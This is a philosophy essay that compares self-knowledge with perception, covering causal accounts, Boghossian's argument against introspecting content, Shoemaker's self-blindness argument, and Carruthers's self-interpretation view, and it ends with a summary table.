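Gibbons's account applies to conscious thoughts, and he holds that part of what makes a thought conscious is that it causes a belief that one has it. Suppose Nora has an unconscious desire, and a neuroscientist implants in her the belief that she has it. The belief is true and she didn't infer it, but it doesn't make the desire conscious, because the desire didn't cause it. Gibbons avoids a regress, in which each belief would have to cause a belief about itself, by saying that the second-order belief is usually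 not conscious and so need not cause a further one.

On this view, neither perception nor self-knowledge requires knowing how the causal link works. Boghossian grants in *Content and Self-Knowledge* that someone can see that a coin is round without knowing how the molecules at its edge are arranged. Similarly, Nora's belief about her thought must have the right causal history, but she doesn't have to know what it is.

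New information can also undermine both perceptual knowledge and self-knowledge. If Nora learns that the lighting in a shop makes white shirts look pink, she should stop trusting her eyes about the shirts' colour. If she learns that she tends to mistake hopes for beliefs when she is tired, she has a reason to doubt her judgement, made when tired, that she believes her team will win.

### Noticing a thought

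Macdonald (2014) takes the comparison with perception further in *In My ‘Mind’s Eye’*. In one example, someone driving home suddenly realises that she has been thinking about that day's job interview and not about the road. The thought seems to have been there before she noticed it, and to have drawn her attention to itself. Macdonald takes this as evidence that the thought and the awareness of it are separate states, and that the thought causes the awareness.

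Macdonald compares the content of a thought with the colour of a lime. Colour is one of the first things we learn about a lime, and it is usually as it appears to people with normal sight in normal conditions. We see the colour without inferring it from anything, whereas we can't see the lime's chemical structure. She thinks we likewise know a conscious thought first of all by its content, which is usually what it seems to be. But she doesn't conclude that introspection is a kind of perception. Being aware of a thought's content involves nothing like the experience of seeing green, and only the thinker can know the thought in this way, whereas anyone with normal sight can see the lime.

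Her account of how one thought can be about another comes from Donald Davidson's analysis of reported speech. When Sam says that Galileo said that the earth moves, he utters the words "the earth moves" himself and reports that Galileo said something with the same content. Similarly, a person who thinks "I am thinking that salt is white" repeats the content of her earlier thought and attributes it to herself. She is right if the two contents match.

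Noticing a thought takes time, so Macdonald thinks that a person's judgement about what she is thinking can fail to match the thought without her detecting it. Someone might be wondering whether Cologne is on the Seine but judge that she is wondering whether it is on the Rhine. Working memory, which keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds, has to preserve the first thought until she makes the judgement, and it sometimes fails. Such a mistake is hard to imagine with a thought one is having right now. Macdonald thinks this is because the present tense hides the short interval between the thought and the judgement.

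Macdonald's account makes self-knowledge more like perception than Gibbons's does. On Gibbons's account, when a thought causes a belief about itself in the normal way, the belief inherits the thought's content and so can't get it wrong. But Macdonald's account lacks Gibbons's explanation of why Oscar, if he has the concepts of both water and twater, uses the right one when he judges what he is thinking. Macdonald can say only that the link between thought and belief is reliable, so mismatches are rare.

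### Why looking inwards may not reveal content

Boghossian thinks that a person could know her thoughts only by inference, by looking inwards or on the basis of no evidence at all, and he finds problems with all three. His argument about looking is the one that bears most directly on perception:

1. A thought's content depends on its relations to other things.
2. Inspecting something reveals at most its intrinsic properties, which are those it has apart from its relations to other things.
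3. Knowing something's intrinsic properties is not enough for knowing its relations.
4. So nobody can know a thought's content just by inspecting the thought.

Coins seem to be a counterexample, because a dime's value depends on its place in an economy, but people can apparently see that it is a dime. Boghossian replies that they infer its value from its size and markings. He imagines a country where coins of every value look exactly alike, and a coin's value depends on which mint made it. Nobody there could learn a coin's value by looking at it. He thinks that thoughts are like these coins, because nothing intrinsic to a thought corresponds to its content.

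The argument doesn't depend on externalism. Even if a thought is about water rather than gin because of its causal role inside the thinker, that role depends on how the thought relates to other things, and nobody can observe the whole causal role of an event by attending to the event itself. A thought about twater is a relevant alternative only for someone like Oscar who has been switched, but Boghossian thinks that a thought about gin is a relevant alternative for anyone.

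Gibbons can accept all of this. If the second-order belief inherits its content, Nora doesn't have to read the content of her thought off its intrinsic properties. This seems a good answer, but it preserves only part of the comparison with perception. Knowledge of content can still depend on a reliable causal link, but it doesn't involve looking at a thought and noticing what it is about.

Knowledge of one's attitudes is harder to explain than knowledge of their contents. If a state is a belief because of its functional role, looking inwards won't reveal that it is a belief. Inheritance doesn't help either, because it covers only content, and Gibbons says he has no account of which features of a state people use to classify it as a belief or a desire.

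Pain may be the easiest case. Boghossian suggests that part of being a pain is seeming like pain to whoever has it, so his doubts about looking inwards need not apply. If the felt quality of a pain is also intrinsic, as Chalmers thinks, looking inwards could reveal it. But if that quality depends on the environment, as Lycan thinks, knowing it raises the same problem as knowing content.

### Mistakes without fault

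Perception is open to brute errors, such as taking a perfect forgery for a dime, but Burge denies that self-knowledge is systematically open to them. As Macdonald explains, he again argues from critical reasoning. If a person's judgements about her own attitudes could go systematically wrong through no fault of hers, examining them wouldn't make her reasoning more reasonable. But it does, so Burge concludes that the connection between these judgements and their truth can't be merely causal and reliable.

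The argument seems to exclude only systematic error. Macdonald accepts that a person has some responsibility for keeping her beliefs in order, but doubts that someone who misidentifies an idle thought about Cologne must be irrational. Her example may not persuade readers who find such a mistake hard to imagine.

*Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott 2017) gives a better example, adapted from an argument by Timothy Williamson, in which someone gradually loses a belief. Suppose Nora is confident in the morning that it will rain, and her confidence falls during the day in steps too small for her to notice. At some moment it drops below the level that belief requires, but she is still disposed to judge that she believes it will rain. If she makes that judgement, she is wrong about her attitude without having been careless or irrational. This looks like a brute error, though a small one.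 She is right about the content throughout, because all her thoughts are about rain.

Errors about pain seem different. If Nora judges too quickly that a prickling is a pain, she could have avoided the mistake by paying attention. A brute error would require a sensation that isn't pain but that she couldn't distinguish from pain even with careful attention. On Kripke's view, this is impossible because any sensation that feels like pain is pain.

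The comparison with perception fails for a further reason in self-verifying judgements, which are partly about themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buras argues that some thoughts are about themselves, and that these thoughts can't be about their causes because nothing causes itself. Causal theorists can reply that their theory describes only one way for a thought to have content, and that there may be others. But then the theory doesn't fully cover the most secure examples of self-knowledge.

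### Could someone be blind to her own beliefs?

Shoemaker objects to any view on which people detect their mental states in roughly the way they detect things around them. According to the "broad perceptual model" he targets, our mental states cause our beliefs about them, but could exist even if we had no such way of knowing about them, just as mountains could exist in a world where no creature could perceive anything. Shoemaker thinks that if beliefs were independent of our knowledge of them in this way, there could be a "self-blind" person. She would have beliefs and be perfectly rational, but could learn about her beliefs only as other people do, by observing what she said and did.

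Shoemaker calls his imaginary self-blind man George, and argues that there could be no such person:

1. George might have good evidence that it is raining, while his behaviour suggested that he didn't believe it. He would then seem to have grounds for saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining."
2. Since George is rational, he can see that this would be an absurd thing to say, and he avoids saying it.
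3. He also understands what belief is. When someone asks whether he believes that it is raining, he knows to answer "yes" whenever he would say that it is raining.
4. He knows when it is appropriate to say "I believe". If he has only a hunch about where his keys are, he says "I believe they are in the office", as anyone else would.
5. So George talks about his beliefs exactly as other people do, and nothing could reveal that he was self-blind.
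6. So self-blindness is impossible, and beliefs are not independent of our way of knowing them.

Parrott points out that George works out what he should say about his beliefs by reasoning from what he takes to be true. This defends Shoemaker against the worry that inferring what George knows from what he says is behaviourism. Parrott seems right, because George is using Evans's method of deciding whether he believes something by considering whether it is true. He doesn't need to observe himself to do this, so he isn't self-blind.

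Parrott grants that self-blindness is impossible but denies that this makes beliefs depend on our knowledge of them. Two properties can be distinct even if things of a certain kind can't have one without the other. Unlike a mountain, a belief always belongs to somebody, and something else about that person might guarantee that she can know about it.

Parrott thinks the guarantee comes from rationality. Suppose he notices that he keeps checking his locks, walks home quickly and looks over his shoulder. This behaviour is good evidence that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it is unsafe. If he knew about all his beliefs in this way, whenever he ascribed a belief to himself he would have to leave open whether it agreed with his own view of the evidence. He argues that a rational person can't always be in this position. She has to be able to ascribe beliefs to herself as views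 she holds because she thinks there are good reasons for them.

Parrott infers that a rational person who has a belief is always disposed to judge that she has it, although she may not make the judgement, and the disposition may fail to operate when she is tired or distracted. This is one difference from perception, since the existence of water in a lake doesn't dispose Oscar to believe it is there. But Parrott points out that a creature able to perceive something is presumably disposed to form beliefs about it without inference. If he is right, Shoemaker's argument rules out a person with no special access to her beliefs, but leaves open how much that access resembles perception.

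His explanation doesn't extend to sensations, because a pain doesn't depend on reasons as a belief does. If nobody could be blind to her own pains, that must be because of what pain is or how beliefs about pain form.

### Interpreting oneself

People often have attitudes they don't know about. In an example Parrott adapts from Peacocke, a man thinks that degrees from his own university are far superior to others, but wouldn't realise it even if someone asked him and he considered the question carefully. People can also keep a belief after they stop judging it to be true. A person may agree that his neighbourhood has become safe but keep checking the locks for years.

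Experiments show that people can be wrong about their own minds while feeling sure they are right. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have made a difference.

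Carruthers uses findings of this sort to support his view that people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves. In his view, they draw on their inner speech, mental images and feelings as well as their behaviour and circumstances. The interpretation is quick and unconscious, so its results seem to be direct knowledge even when they are wrong.

If Carruthers is right, people don't know their attitudes as directly as they think, and brute errors about attitudes should be fairly common, because an interpreter can be unlucky in her evidence. But his view doesn't require anyone to be like George, who has only the evidence that other people have. On his view, knowing one's own attitudes is also more like knowing other minds than like seeing a lime.

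Boghossian's objection to Ryle applies less well to Carruthers. Someone can think "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias" and know what she has thought before the thought affects her behaviour. On Ryle's account, she has nothing to infer this from, but Carruthers can say that she hears the sentence in inner speech. She still has to interpret the sentence, however, and it isn't obvious what evidence she could have that her interpretation is right.

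The experimental evidence also bears more on some kinds of self-knowledge than on others. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, but they knew which pair they preferred, and nothing suggests they were wrong about what they were thinking at the time. The man with the hidden view about degrees is ignorant of a standing belief, not of a conscious thought. Carruthers himself allows that people have direct access to their sensations. The case for self-interpretation is therefore strongest for attitudes, for which Gibbons offers no account.

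| Question | Perceiving the surroundings | Knowing a thought's content | Knowing one's attitude | Knowing a sensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what is known cause the belief about it? | Yes | Yes, for Gibbons and Macdonald, but not if the judgement contains the thought | Probably, but nobody has agreed which features of the attitude matter | Probably |
| Must the person know how the link works? | No | No | No | No |
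| Could looking reveal it? | Yes for colour and shape, no for hidden chemistry | No, if Boghossian is right | No, if functional role makes it the attitude it is | Yes, if its felt quality is intrinsic |
| Can someone be wrong through no fault of her own? | Yes | Not in self-verifying judgements, though perhaps in others | Yes, for example when a belief fades gradually | Probably not, if she attends to how it feels |
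| Could a rational person lack any special access to it? | Yes, since she might be unable to perceive | Not to conscious thoughts, for Gibbons | No, for Shoemaker and Parrott | Probably not, but rationality doesn't explain why |
| How far does the evidence for self-interpretation apply? | Not applicable | Very little | A good deal, especially to standing beliefs | Hardly at all |
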